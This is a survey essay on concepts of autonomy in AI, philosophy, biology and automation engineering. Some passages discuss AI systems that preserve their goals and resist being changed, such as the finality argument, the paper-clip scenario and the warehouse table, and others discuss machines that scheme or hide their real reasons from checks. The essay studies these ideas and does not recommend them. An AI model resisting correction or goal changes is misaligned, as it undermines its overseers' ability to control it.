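Castelfranchi's agent needs what he called a "double filter" against influence to keep control of its own mind. One filter governs which beliefs it accepts, using tests that include relevance, credibility and the agent's competence about its own mental states. The other governs which goals it adopts.

In an invented case, a hospital's pharmacy robot has to bring medicines to the third floor by 11:40. At 11:20 the laboratory's robot, which controls the lift that morning, sends a message asking the pharmacy robot to take up some blood samples as well, and offers to hold the lift in return.

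1. **Is the message relevant?** The pharmacy robot needs the lift for its own delivery, so it considers the message further. It could have ignored a notice about the car park.
2. **Is it credible?** The message comes from the laboratory robot's usual address, the laboratory robot has kept earlier promises, and the day's schedule lists the samples. The pharmacy robot now believes that the laboratory robot wants the samples moved and will hold the lift. It has gained two beliefs but no new goal.
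3. **Would adopting the goal serve a goal it already has?** Fetching the samples takes four minutes, while waiting for the lift could take fifteen. The detour helps the medicines arrive on time, so the pharmacy robot adopts the goal.
4. **What does it intend to do?** It plans to collect the samples and then go to the lift. If it learns at 11:25 that a nurse has already taken them up, its reason for wanting them moved disappears, and it drops the goal without needing an instruction to stop.

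If the laboratory robot had offered nothing in return and helping had served none of the pharmacy robot's own goals, the request would have failed at the third step. A robot with only executive autonomy would not have reached that step. It would have checked whether the sender was allowed to give it tasks and, if so, started work.

Offers and threats work only on the goal filter. By offering lift time, the laboratory robot can make it worthwhile for the pharmacy robot to carry samples, but it can't make the pharmacy robot believe that a corridor is clear. The pharmacy robot might agree to *say* that the corridor is clear, but the offer is no evidence that it is. Castelfranchi called this the "Pascal law", presumably after Pascal's wager, which gives people a reason to want to believe in God but no evidence that God exists.

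Other agents can change such an agent's goals only by changing its beliefs, so the most effective way to control it is a good lie. If the laboratory robot lied convincingly that the lift was about to close for repairs, the pharmacy robot might abandon its delivery for reasons entirely its own. *Bounded autonomy* (2007), a summary of a book by Rosaria Conte and Castelfranchi, describes agents as open to this kind of influence. One agent can get another to adopt a goal that isn't in the other's interest, partly because agents can hold false beliefs about their interests. In a commentary in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, edited by Duch, Tan and Franklin (2012), Castelfranchi accordingly listed "autonomy in believing" beside autonomy about goals. An agent with this kind of autonomy has its own sources of information and can resist wrong suggestions.

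### Why dependence should limit autonomy

Castelfranchi also argued that social dependence and power *should* limit an agent's autonomy. The pharmacy robot needs a lift that the laboratory robot controls, so the laboratory robot has power over it. If the pharmacy robot refused every outside request to protect its independence, the medicines would be late. To achieve its own goals, an agent has to give weight to the goals of those it depends on.

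Another reason concerns the whole group. If agents adopt each other's goals mostly out of self-interest, agents that needed nothing from one another would have little incentive to cooperate.

In *Again on Agents' Autonomy* (2001), Castelfranchi based his whole theory of autonomy on an agent's reliance on others for a resource it lacks. Castelfranchi and Falcone pointed out in *Founding Autonomy* (2004) that belonging to a group restricts what an agent may do, but can also supply powers and resources that make the agent less dependent elsewhere. For example, a hospital's pharmacy robot must follow the hospital's rules, but its hospital pass lets it through doors that are closed to outsiders.

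Motivational autonomy can both help and hinder the user of such an agent. Most people who delegate a task want the agent to have plenty of executive autonomy, but they don't want to bargain over whether the task is worth doing. Castelfranchi's 2012 commentary calls autonomy while acting "on behalf of" somebody a very special issue for artificial agents. A contract and a salary settle the matter for a human employee, but it isn't obvious what would replace the salary for a machine.

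### Luck and d'Inverno: objects, agents and motivations

Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, tried to make the idea of having one's own goals precise enough to program. They wrote their definitions in Z, a language for specifying software that uses set theory. In plain notation, the three levels are:

- **object** = attributes + actions
- **agent** = object + goals, with at least one goal
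- **autonomous agent** = agent + motivations, with at least one motivation

An attribute is any perceivable feature of the world, and an action is an event that changes the state of the environment. A goal is a set of attributes describing a state of affairs to bring about. Every agent is an object, but only some objects are agents, and only some agents are autonomous.

The middle level is very inclusive. An unused coffee cup on a table is an object, with attributes such as being white and stable, and the ability to hold liquid. When somebody fills it with coffee, it becomes that person's agent for storing coffee, because it satisfies a goal even though it doesn't literally have one. It becomes an object again when nobody needs it. A waiter who sees a half-full cup of tea has to judge whether it is still someone's agent before clearing it away. A robot with power but no goal is an object,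 because it could only move at random. If it has the goal of riveting a panel onto a hull, it is an agent, even if that goal is only implicit in its design.

The cup gets its goal from a person, and a robot might get its goal from another robot. In Luck and d'Inverno's account, this chain begins with agents that generate goals from motivations. A motivation is a desire or preference that can give rise to goals and that affects how the agent reasons about them. Their example is greed, which doesn't describe any state of the world but may lead someone to form the goal of robbing a bank.

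The difference also appears in how the two kinds of agent choose what to do:

- **agent:** next actions = f(goals, perceptions, environment)
- **autonomous agent:** next actions = f(motivations, goals, perceptions, environment)

Two autonomous agents with the same goal in the same place may therefore act differently. An autonomous agent can change its goals and remain the same agent, whereas changing an ordinary agent's goals formally produces a different agent.

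Luck and d'Inverno describe a factory robot with three motivations: achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally generates goals of attaching tyres to cars. When its power is low, hunger may lead it to replace the current goal with recharging. If it has worked so long that it might overheat, self-preservation may produce the goal of pausing. They consider the robot autonomous because it generates these goals in response to its situation and nobody imposes them on it.

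But the robot's designer installed its motivations. Luck and d'Inverno define its "achievement" as fixing tyres onto cars on a production line, which is the goal a car manufacturer would want it to have. The robot chooses when to recharge, but it recharges to serve a purpose its designer chose. It is therefore little more autonomous than the planning robots before it when judged by Boden's question of where the controlling mechanisms come from.

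Witten points out that nature gives goals to animals, just as designers give them to machines. This is the natural defence of calling such machines autonomous. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe say in a later paper, *Autonomy*, that we can regard an agent's motivations as innate.

Even if we accept this defence, the definition is too easy to satisfy. The maker of a programmable thermostat set to 20 degrees by day and 16 at night could call the two temperatures goals, and say that the program generates them from a motivation called "comfort". The formal definition allows this because its only requirement is at least one motivation. The tyre robot's "achievement" may have the same problem, because a car with its tyres on is a describable state of the world, and so looks more like a goal than a motivation such as greed.

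Luck and d'Inverno also took autonomy to be absolute, something that an agent either has or lacks. Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe concluded that dependence doesn't reduce it. For example, a patient who can't leave her bed has to ask a nurse for a cup of tea. On their account she is fully autonomous, since the wish for tea is hers, while on Castelfranchi's she depends on the nurse for the tea. The two accounts are compatible, because she has motivational autonomy but is not autonomous from the nurse as regards tea. We can describe that lack of autonomy only if we treat autonomy as a relation, as Castelfranchi does, rather than as absolute.

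### Why a rational agent might keep its goal for ever

Neither account settles whether an agent could come to reject the goals or motivations it started with. Many writers on the risks of advanced AI, among them the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Steve Omohundro, have argued that a rational agent would not. In *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig calls their reasoning the finality argument. It runs as follows:

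1. A rational agent has a final goal, and it judges every possible action by how well the action serves that goal.
2. Changing the final goal is itself a possible action.
3. After the change, the agent would work for something else, so the present goal would be less likely to succeed.
4. Judged by the present goal, the change is therefore a bad action, and the agent won't take it.

Suppose a machine's goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It predicts that it will make a million if it keeps this goal, and a thousand if it changes its goal to making staples. The change would also produce a million staples, but these don't affect the decision because the machine evaluates the change by its current goal. It would have reason to give up that goal only in the unusual case where doing so led to more paper clips.

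The conclusion that greater intelligence would not change a machine's goals is both frightening and reassuring. In Bostrom's scenario, a machine with the goal of making paper clips becomes far more intelligent than people and converts the universe into paper clips, without ever rejecting the goal as absurd. But a machine that began with the goal of serving humanity would keep that goal just as reliably.

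People do change their deepest aims, as when someone gives up a political cause to devote herself to her family. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution gave humans a jumble of competing drives, so there was no single final goal to abandon. They also reply that expecting an intelligent being to reconsider a silly goal attributes human habits to machines. Totschnig finds both replies plausible up to a point, but he bases his case on a different argument.

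### Totschnig's reply

Totschnig reserves "full autonomy" for the ability to decide one's own final goal, which is close to what Smithers meant by making one's own laws. He argues that a general AI, meaning one that broadly understands the world, including itself, may well have this ability. The finality argument assumes that what an agent wants is separate from what it believes about the world, but Totschnig thinks the two are connected in two ways.

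One difficulty is deciding what the goal means. Steve Petersen asked whether an object shaped like a paper clip still counts as one after the machine has used up all the paper and all the people who might clip it. If it doesn't, the machine has a reason to stop well before then. A designer could specify an alloy, a shape and a range of sizes instead, but technical terms also depend on theories. The definition of the metre, for example, refers to light, a vacuum and the second. If a goal mentioned the aether or phlogiston, which physicists and chemists once believed in, we would have to decide whether to drop the goal or work out what its designers would have wanted had they known better. A machine that learned far more than its designers might face the same decision about their instructions.

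The other connection concerns whether the goal is worth pursuing. According to Totschnig, a general AI would understand that a goal is worth pursuing only if it serves some value, and would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid to it. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, evolution or an individual's will, but Totschnig expects the machine to change its original goal whichever theory is right. He concludes that we needn't fear a paper clip machine, but also that we can't hope to keep a superhuman AI under control by giving it the right goal.

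### What can be said against the reply

The point about meaning is sound but proves less than Totschnig wants. Someone who has promised to buy a friend the healthiest food in the shop will buy different things as nutritional science advances, without choosing a new aim. In a passage that Totschnig quotes, Bostrom expects that a developing AI might find its earlier ideas about value confused, and hopes that it would come to understand an unchanged final value better. But it makes little practical difference to the designers whether the machine has revised its goal or only its interpretation, because Totschnig is right that they can't predict what it will do in either case.

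The point about validity doesn't establish that a machine that understands a norm will follow it. An anthropologist can understand a taboo perfectly, including why people consider it binding, and still not feel bound by it. In the same way, a machine could understand that people expect a goal to have a justification, agree that its own goal has none, and carry on making paper clips. It would stop only if it already cared about having a justified goal, and the dispute is over whether every general intelligence would care about that. According to Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", it need not, because more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

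In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) responded to Totschnig as a computer scientist and disagreed with both sides. She doubted that a fixed final goal rules out full autonomy. A machine that always aimed to serve humanity could start making paper clips, notice when the world had enough, and move on to something more useful. Totschnig would probably object that its highest goal never changes, but most people watching would call it fully autonomous.

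She also doubted that real machines would satisfy the finality argument. The argument requires an agent to foresee which actions will change its goal, but no model of the world is perfect, so the agent might change its goal by accident. Limits on time and memory may also make it sensible to settle for a good enough action. Some AI systems don't maximise anything. In the planning tradition, a goal is a state that the system either reaches or doesn't, so it might be "enough paper clips" rather than "as many as possible".

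Dennis leaves open the possibility, which Totschnig dismisses, that designers might impose the values as well as the goals. She mentions Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", which can veto an autonomous weapon's targeting decisions according to a symbolic version of the laws of war. The governor cannot give the weapon a new goal, but Dennis thinks a similar mechanism could. A fully autonomous machine might still be friendly if its designers could state their values accurately and make them permanent, but nobody yet knows how to do either.

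Totschnig accuses his opponents of imagining future AI in the image of today's machines, and he models it on general human intelligence instead. The philosopher Segerdahl (2022), discussing Totschnig's article on a research ethics blog, asked whether looking for the right human self-image to project onto AI is a meaningful aim at all.

The finality argument is best read as a conditional claim. If an agent judges everything by one fixed goal and foresees the results of its actions well, it has a strong reason to keep that goal. It is much harder to say whether a trained language model meets this condition, since no engineer has written down a final goal for it. Training can also change a model's behaviour from outside, as when researchers made GPT-4o hostile by training it on examples of insecure code, but the dispute is not about such changes.

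### Bound by reasons

Hooker and Kim (2019), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, believe that the field has misunderstood autonomy. They quote Franklin and Graesser, and Luck and d'Inverno, as equating autonomy with independence. On this view, ethics can only be a restriction from outside. A care robot autonomous in this sense might microwave its owner's cat for dinner. Hooker and Kim follow Kant in arguing that ethics is part of autonomy.

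Hooker and Kim begin by distinguishing action from mere behaviour. A hiccup has causes, but nobody hiccups for a reason. If I hold my breath to stop the hiccups, causes in my brain explain what I do, but so do my reasons. Hooker and Kim call behaviour autonomous action if it can also be explained by reasons. They add that reasons can explain an action only if they are coherent, and that ethical principles are simply conditions of coherence. It follows that an autonomous action cannot be unethical.

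The main condition is a "generalization principle", which requires an agent's reasons for acting to be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Suppose a self-driving ambulance uses its siren for non-emergency patients so that they arrive sooner. If every ambulance did this, other drivers would start to ignore sirens and nobody would arrive sooner, so the ambulance's reason is inconsistent with every ambulance acting on it. The principle doesn't forbid all lying. The people who told the Nazi police that they didn't know where Anne Frank was wanted to avoid giving her away, and lying would still achieve this if everyone in their position lied.

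A second principle forbids interfering with other agents' coherent plans. A robot may pull you out of the path of a car you haven't seen, because you planned to cross only if no car was coming. It may grab your arm to stop you from stealing a phone, because theft normally fails the generalization test. But it may not lock you in a closet to stop you from falsifying your tax return, because that would also keep you from doing many things you are entitled to do.

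To be autonomous in this sense, a machine has to produce reasons for what it does and test them. Hooker and Kim point out that a neural network's output is a cause of a robot's behaviour but not a reason for it. They consider autonomous machines of this kind extremely hard to build, perhaps feasible only in limited domains such as driving or housework, and they don't claim that anyone should build them.

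The weakest premise is that a reason valid for one agent must be valid for every agent. An egoist, human or artificial, could answer that it lies because *it* benefits, and that it does not want others to lie. Hooker and Kim consider this irrational, but the egoist's plan may still be effective. Their conclusion also implies that a burglar who plans a break-in for months is not acting autonomously, although courts punish such planning more severely.

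If Hooker and Kim are right about the concept, a machine that schemes against its owners would not count as autonomous, but it would be just as hard to stop. They recognize this and ask that any independent machine also have true autonomy. Someone would then have to check that the reasons a machine gives are the ones it acts on. The ambulance's designer could hide the bad rule by splitting it into hundreds of narrow ones, each for one route and one hour, and each would pass the test. An AI system can also be wrong about itself, as Anthropic's model was when it described the schoolbook method of addition after using a different one.

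### When the owner changes its mind

The theories differ on what to expect when people want a machine to stop doing what it has always done. For example, a very capable machine might have run a warehouse for years with the goal of shipping as many parcels as possible. The company now decides to close the warehouse and put the machine in charge of its archives.

| If the machine is ... | ... the company should expect that |
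|---|---|
| autonomous only in execution | it will take the new goal and work out how to run an archive |
| motivationally autonomous, as Castelfranchi describes | it will agree if it believes that agreeing serves its own goals, so it matters who controls its electricity |
| autonomous in Luck and d'Inverno's sense | its motivations will decide: a drive to ship parcels will go on producing shipping goals, a drive to serve the company will not |
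| a rational agent with a fixed final goal | it will try to prevent the change, because the change means fewer parcels |
| fully autonomous in Totschnig's sense | it may accept either goal or reject both, depending on what it has come to value |
| truly autonomous in Hooker and Kim's sense | it will not obstruct the company's legitimate plan, but it will refuse to deceive customers merely for convenience |

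Only the machine with executive autonomy can be relied on to follow the order because it is an order. The unpredictability of the others is one reason some researchers would ban fully autonomous AI. But as long as the company wants parcels shipped, all six machines might ship them equally well, so the company could not tell which one it owned even after years of good service.

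## Autonomy as self-maintenance: the biological meaning

Some biologists consider a system autonomous if it produces and maintains itself. Their basic case is a living thing such as a bacterium, which nobody designed and which seeks out sugar and uses it to rebuild itself. A tyre-fitting robot also seeks what it needs, but its "hunger" sends it to the charger because a designer connected the two.

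The idea reached AI through artificial life, a field that studies living things by building models of them. Varela and Paul Bourgine organised the field's first European conference in 1991 and edited its proceedings, *Toward a Practice of Autonomous Systems* (1992). *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?* (Froese and Di Paolo, 2008) quotes their introduction, which describes autonomy as the capacity of living things "to be, to assert their existence" and to give their surroundings significance. But the volume also contained papers by Brooks, Maes and other roboticists, whose machines did not produce themselves.

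### A cell and its membrane

Varela had worked out the idea in Chile with the biologist Humberto Maturana. In a 1973 essay, which appears in their book *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they described living things as a special kind of machine. They called it autopoietic, from the Greek for "self-producing".

A bacterium takes in nutrients, and its chemical reactions turn them into new molecules. Some of these are enzymes, which speed up the reactions. Others become part of the membrane around the cell. Without the membrane, the enzymes and their raw materials would drift apart, and the reactions that build it would stop.

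Maturana and Varela define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components. These components keep regenerating the network and mark the machine off from its surroundings as a distinct unit.

A cell can replace its molecules and still be the same cell, as long as this pattern of production continues. Maturana and Varela called the pattern the cell's organisation. A cell keeps its own organisation steady, much as a thermostat keeps a temperature steady. They considered the cell autonomous because all its other changes are subordinate to maintaining that organisation.

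A car also depends on many processes working together, but its engine doesn't make its own pistons. A factory made them, by processes that have nothing to do with driving. Maturana and Varela called a machine "allopoietic" if its product is something other than itself, and held that no such machine is autonomous.

### A membrane on a grid

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, built a computer model to find out whether anything simpler than a bacterium could meet the definition. In the model, as Varela (1997) describes it in *Patterns of Life*, particles move at random on a two-dimensional grid.

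1. A catalyst turns raw material into links.
2. The links join into chains, and sometimes a chain closes into a loop with the catalyst inside.
3. Raw material passes through the loop easily, links hardly at all, and the catalyst never. New links therefore collect inside.
4. Links decay after a while. When one in the loop decays, a loose link can fill the gap.

The membrane gets repaired because the loop has trapped a supply of spare links, not because the program contains a rule for repair.

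However, nothing in the model makes the catalyst, which, as *Genealogies of organizational closure* (Rubin, Roli and colleagues, 2026) points out, came from outside the system. Strictly, then, the model does not meet the definition it was meant to illustrate, which requires the network to produce its essential components.

### Closed, but not sealed off

In *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979), Varela separated autonomy from chemistry. His "closure thesis", first published a year earlier, holds that every autonomous system is organisationally closed, meaning that its processes depend on one another to arise and continue, and together form a unit that an observer can recognise. The processes no longer have to manufacture anything, so the definition could also apply to a nervous system or a social group.

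A closed system in this sense still exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, as a cell does when it feeds. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) state the condition more exactly in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*. Every process in the system must depend on at least one other process in it, though it may also depend on outside conditions. The processes must also be precarious, meaning that each would tend to run down without the others.

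A smoking habit might qualify as autonomous in this sense. Each cigarette sustains the craving that leads to the next, and if either the smoking or the craving stopped, the other would tend to fade. A thermostat and a heater also affect each other in a loop, but neither keeps the other in existence, and both would remain unchanged for years if someone disconnected them.

### Why the robots of the 1990s fail

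Herbert's existence as a distinct object did not depend on anything it did. Its motors and chips would have lasted at least as long if it had never fetched a can. In *Autonomy*, Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo accept that, on Varela's account, all the robots of their time and most if not all artificial agents were "by constitution non-autonomous", a phrase from the 1974 article.

Learning doesn't change this. Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that if a system cannot rebuild itself, its design will eventually limit how far it can change, however adaptable it seems. The factory cart might learn to use another aisle, but its designer chose how it learns and what it can sense.

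Pier Luigi Luisi's group made droplets that came closer to being autonomous than any of these robots. The droplets, which Varela describes, were reverse micelles, tiny drops of water with a skin of soap-like molecules. A chemical reaction in them made more of the molecules that form the skin.

Varela argues that a system that makes its own boundary also makes its own laws, because producing itself gives it a point of view from which things matter. Sugar has no significance until there is a bacterium that can use it to stay in existence. By contrast, a flat battery was a problem for Connell, who wanted Herbert to run, but not for Herbert.

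This answer explains how a system could have a stake in what happens without anyone giving it one. But the bacterium inherited its chemistry and can't decide to care about something else, so it lacks what Totschnig calls full autonomy. People can act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. In *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models* (2008), Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez accept that more complex agents have motives beyond survival. In 1973, Maturana and Varela denied that organisms have purposes at all, although Varela moved away from this view near the end of his life.

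### Smithers on regulating oneself

In the article that followed *Patterns of Life* in the same issue of *Brain and Cognition*, Smithers complained that AI used the word "autonomous" loosely. He called the usage weak, because a word such as "self-powered" would be clearer for a robot that carries its own battery, and varied, because no single concept lay behind the different uses. He wanted to restore the older meaning, making one's own laws, which he linked closely to having one's own identity.

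Smithers contrasted this with self-regulation. A robot that slows down to stay within a speed limit regulates itself, but somebody else chose the limit. To be autonomous in his sense, it would have to make such rules itself, and he thought no robot built by then did.

Smithers expected robots to need this ability in the places where people live and work, because the general layout there stays much the same while the details change unpredictably. City streets are such places, and driverless cars now navigate them under rules that their makers and legislators set. Machines have therefore achieved more through self-regulation and training than Smithers expected. One can still accept his definition, with or without Varela's further condition that an autonomous system must produce itself.

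### Behavioural and constitutive autonomy

Froese and colleagues proposed separate names for the two things researchers called autonomy. A system has behavioural autonomy if it interacts with its environment in a stable or flexible way, regardless of who made it. It has constitutive autonomy if it produces and maintains its own organisation, as a cell does.

Behavioural autonomy lets researchers compare a robot with an insect, but it is hard to say exactly what the two have in common, and nearly every robot meets the usual requirements. Constitutive autonomy has a more precise definition, but the definition excludes almost everything people have built, so a researcher who accepted only that definition could learn little about autonomy from robots.

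Froese and colleagues tried to keep both the behavioural and the constitutive meanings by treating them as two dimensions of autonomy, which come together in living things. A machine could then score high on behaviour and low on constitution. For behaviour, they suggested borrowing measures from the mathematics of dynamical systems, such as relaxation time, the time a system takes to return to its earlier state after a disturbance. If someone shoves two walking robots and one recovers its stride in a second while the other needs five, the first is more stable.

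They had more trouble explaining how the two dimensions are connected. An animal's constitution determines what it must do to survive, such as staying within a range of temperatures. Beer had suggested a shortcut in which the modeller takes the animal's existence for granted, lists the conditions that would destroy it, and studies only the behaviour that avoids them. Froese and colleagues observed that such an agent is constitutively autonomous "by definition only". Beer admitted that the separation was somewhat artificial, because an animal's behaviour is closely connected to how its body maintains itself.

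The proposal is therefore more of a research plan than a finished theory. But it let Froese and colleagues give a clear answer about progress since the 1991 conference. They concluded that artificial agents had become more autonomous in behaviour, but that most research had not addressed constitutive autonomy. A year later, Froese and Di Paolo explored whether simulated evolution could produce a constitutively autonomous system and reported that their model did not meet all the criteria.

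### Does constitutive autonomy come in degrees?

In 1979 Varela wrote that a system either is autopoietic or isn't, with nothing in between. The grid model shows why this is plausible, since even a long chain of links won't hold the particles together until the chain closes.

Others disagreed. Mark Bickhard defined an autonomous system as one that actively contributes to its own persistence, and contributions can be large or small. Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno described autonomy as an open process in which a system generates more and more of the constraints on its own activity.

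Moreno and colleagues objected that Maturana and Varela's theory leaves out history. Because every living thing has the same kind of organisation in this theory, it cannot explain how some organisms became more autonomous than others. Moreno and colleagues thought that autonomy increases as an organism controls more of its dealings with its environment and develops more levels of internal regulation, as happened when the nervous system evolved. They rejected self-modification as a simple measure of autonomy, because many single-celled organisms are better at repairing and reshaping themselves than large animals are.

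They still set a lower limit. A candle flame can recover from a small puff of air, as its temperature rises and the upward flow of air resumes, but it only reacts and can't choose between actions. A cell, by contrast, has an internal mechanism that uses energy to move ions across its membrane against their natural flow, which protects the cell from a dangerous build-up of pressure.

These positions are partly compatible, because closure could be a threshold with many degrees of autonomy above it. They still conflict over systems below the threshold, which include nearly all machines. Under Bickhard's definition, even the flame might have a small degree of autonomy, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it.

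### A robot that recharges itself

Di Paolo and Iizuka list "self-recharging" among the loose meanings of "autonomous", even though a cleaning robot that finds its own charger needs less help than one that somebody has to plug in. Unlike a cell, which falls apart when its metabolism fails for good, a robot that misses its charger stops but stays intact, so its owner can restart it by charging it a month later.

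A series of more capable robots makes the disagreement about degrees easier to see.

| The robot ... | Closure as all or nothing | Self-maintenance by degrees |
|---|---|---|
| waits for someone to plug it in | Not autonomous | None |
| recharges itself | Not autonomous | A little |
| also prints and fits new parts as the old ones wear out | Not autonomous | More |
| also makes its batteries, chips and printer from raw materials | Possibly autonomous | A great deal |

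An engineer may call the second robot autonomous because it has cleaned for a month without help, while a biologist may disagree because it can't rebuild itself. Both are right, since the engineer means behavioural autonomy and the biologist means constitutive autonomy. This distinction isn't enough to classify the third robot.

It also doesn't rule out building the fourth. Varela thought that people could in principle make autopoietic systems. Di Paolo and Iizuka argue that a designer would set up conditions under which a system could form itself, instead of specifying the finished system. This is their reply to the apparent contradiction in designing something that makes its own laws.

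### A program that copies itself

Varela considered reproduction a secondary feature of life, because a distinct unit must exist before it can be reproduced. A mule is alive even though it is nearly always sterile. A simple self-copying program is not alive by this standard, because it makes new copies but does nothing to maintain the one that is running. Rubin and colleagues apply a similar standard to John von Neumann's self-reproducing automata, theoretical machines that build copies of themselves, and call them "heteronomous" because their rules come from outside.

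Shoch and Hupp's worm is a harder case. Its segments replaced one another, and a lone segment would have disappeared when its computer restarted. The worm did not make the computers it ran on, so it was not autopoietic in the physical sense. But Varela's broader definition requires only that the processes sustain one another and form a recognisable unit, and the worm's processes arguably did both. Anyone who finds it absurd that the worm qualifies has a reason to require physical self-production again.

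Researchers also disagree about whether software could ever qualify as autonomous in this sense. Rubin and colleagues argue that no algorithm can fully capture the way a living thing produces the conditions of its own existence, although computers can simulate parts of the process. In 2009, Matteo Mossio and others had published a computable model of this kind of closure. Rubin and colleagues reply that the model works only if a computation can run forever. This objection is weak for a worm or an operating system, since neither has a final answer to reach. Their claim that present-day AI lacks closure is stronger, because a language model's weights stay the same on a disk whether or not anyone is using it, and people maintain the machines it runs on.

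An operator who knew whether a system had constitutive autonomy still would not know how hard it was to stop. A bacterium has constitutive autonomy by every definition here, yet a drop of bleach will kill it. It is unclear whether the worm has it, but Shoch and Hupp could not get rid of the worm by restarting the machines.

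## Degrees of autonomy and the division of control between people and machines

An engineer putting a machine to work needs to know which decisions it should make and which a person should keep. From the late 1970s, engineers described the options as levels of autonomy, on a scale from a person deciding everything to a machine deciding everything.

### Ten levels

The best-known scale comes from research on undersea vehicles. Divers were reaching the depths at which they could no longer work safely, and nobody could yet build a robot to do the job alone. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how a person and a computer could share control of a vehicle's arms and sensors, and distinguished ten levels. The table lists them in the short form used by the human-robot interaction guide *Autonomy*, with an invented example in which a pipe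 on the seabed leaks and somebody has to close one of eight valves.

| Level | The computer ... | When the pipe leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | offers no help | The operator works out which valve to close, and closes it |
| 2 | offers all the options | It lists the eight valves |
| 3 | narrows them down | It lists the three valves upstream of the leak |
| 4 | suggests one | It suggests valve 5 |
| 5 | acts if the person approves | It closes valve 5 once the operator presses "yes" |
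| 6 | acts unless the person objects in time | It closes valve 5 after 30 seconds unless the operator presses "no" |
| 7 | acts, then reports | It closes valve 5 and tells the operator |
| 8 | acts, and reports if asked | It closes valve 5 and answers questions about it |
| 9 | acts, and reports if it decides to | It closes valve 5, and the operator may never hear of it |
| 10 | decides everything and ignores the person | It closes whichever valve it selects, whatever the operator does |

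Levels 5 and 6 differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. The valve stays open at level 5 and closes at level 6. If the operator never reacts within 30 seconds, a system designed for level 6 is in practice working at level 7. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the operator learns afterwards, which affects the chance of correcting a mistake.

The scale measures independence from the operator but not where the goals come from. Bernard Zeigler, a simulation specialist at the University of Arizona, included goals in the levels of autonomy described in *High Autonomy Systems*, a paper for the 1990 conference in Tucson. At the lowest level, a system uses models of its surroundings to achieve objectives that people have set. At the middle level, it can also reorganise itself after a major change in its surroundings. At the highest level, it develops its own objectives and builds any new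 models they require.

A vehicle at Zeigler's highest level might decide, without prompting, to survey the pipes for corrosion. It could still ask permission before closing a valve, which would put it at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A high rating on one scale therefore doesn't imply a high rating on the other.

### The work that remains

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. Designers automate the parts they understand well enough to program and leave the operator with whatever remains. The operator also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

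Taking over from the computer is the hardest part of the operator's job, because something has already gone wrong and the operator has had little practice. An operator who has not closed a valve by hand for two years may have to do so in murky water, with a faulty sensor and no clear idea of what the computer has just done. Watching the computer is hard too, because people can't concentrate for much more than half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better than people, the operator may be unable to tell when it is wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

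*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) supports part of this with an experiment that compared several divisions of labour in a simulated control task. People performed best when the computer carried out the actions, as long as the automation worked. When the automation failed, people who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well. The US Federal Aviation Administration drew similar conclusions in *Automation* (2003), part of a design standard. The standard states that users can't stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it and may lose their skills through inactivity.

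Bainbridge's argument is weaker for a machine that never has to hand control back to a person, such as an automatic lift, which doesn't need a trained operator on standby. The problem is worst when a machine works well enough that its operators get bored but still fails often enough that they have to take over.

### Four ratings instead of one

Sheridan later helped to split the single scale into several. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work that a machine can take over into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and doing it. Each part can have its own level of automation. To choose the levels, a designer first considers how they will affect people's workload, awareness, vigilance and skills, then how reliable the machine is and how serious a wrong decision would be.

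Suppose we rate two designs for the leaking pipe from 1 to 10 on each part, with invented numbers.

| Design | Gathering | Analysing | Deciding | Acting | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors locate the leak and the computer suggests a valve, which the operator closes | 9 | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5.5 |
| The operator reads the gauges, works out roughly where the leak is and types it in, and the computer selects and closes a valve | 2 | 3 | 8 | 9 | 5.5 |

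The two designs have the same average, but when the computer reaches a wrong conclusion, it only makes a suggestion in one design and closes a valve in the other. Miller and Parasuraman argued that single scales in general average over subtasks and are more useful when applied to each subtask separately.

The University of Queensland's guide *Autonomy* applies the same idea to aircraft. A simple autopilot holds course and height, a better one plots a route, and some systems can land the aircraft, but people still refuel it. The aircraft as a whole does not become autonomous at any definite point. We can agree to call it autonomous once certain critical functions are, as long as we remember that this is shorthand.

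In 2013, Bradshaw and colleagues separated self-sufficiency from self-directedness and also rejected numbered levels of autonomy as a guide for planning research. The steps are not equal in size, and their order can depend on the task, so a project to raise a machine "from level 4 to level 6" has no clear technical meaning. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Defense Department, had recommended abandoning such levels the year before. But levels remain useful for describing who controls a particular decision, such as who has to press which button before a valve closes.

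### Shneiderman against Maes

In 1997 Maes debated Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, at two conferences. Excerpts appeared as *Direct Manipulation vs. Interface Agents*. Maes defended assistants like the mail agent, which let users set thresholds for when it could act alone. Shneiderman wanted people to control their software directly.

Shneiderman favored displays that show all the options and respond immediately. Someone looking for a film could move sliders for year and length, and unsuitable titles would disappear from the screen. Every step is quick, visible and reversible, so the user understands what happened and feels responsible for the result. An agent that acts on a guess about the user's wishes makes the result harder to predict. Shneiderman also worried that talk of intelligent agents tempted designers to neglect the interface.

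Maes replied that people had more information and more computer tasks than they could manage by hand. Many users had no training, and the contents of a network changed while they slept. People would delegate some of the work, as they did to travel agents, even if they could have done it better themselves. Maes agreed that users must understand and control their agents, and did not want agents to replace direct manipulation.

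The two sides of the disagreement were partly discussing different tasks. Sliders work well for choosing a film tonight, but they can't track new films over the next six months. An agent can, though it will sometimes miss a film its user would have liked.

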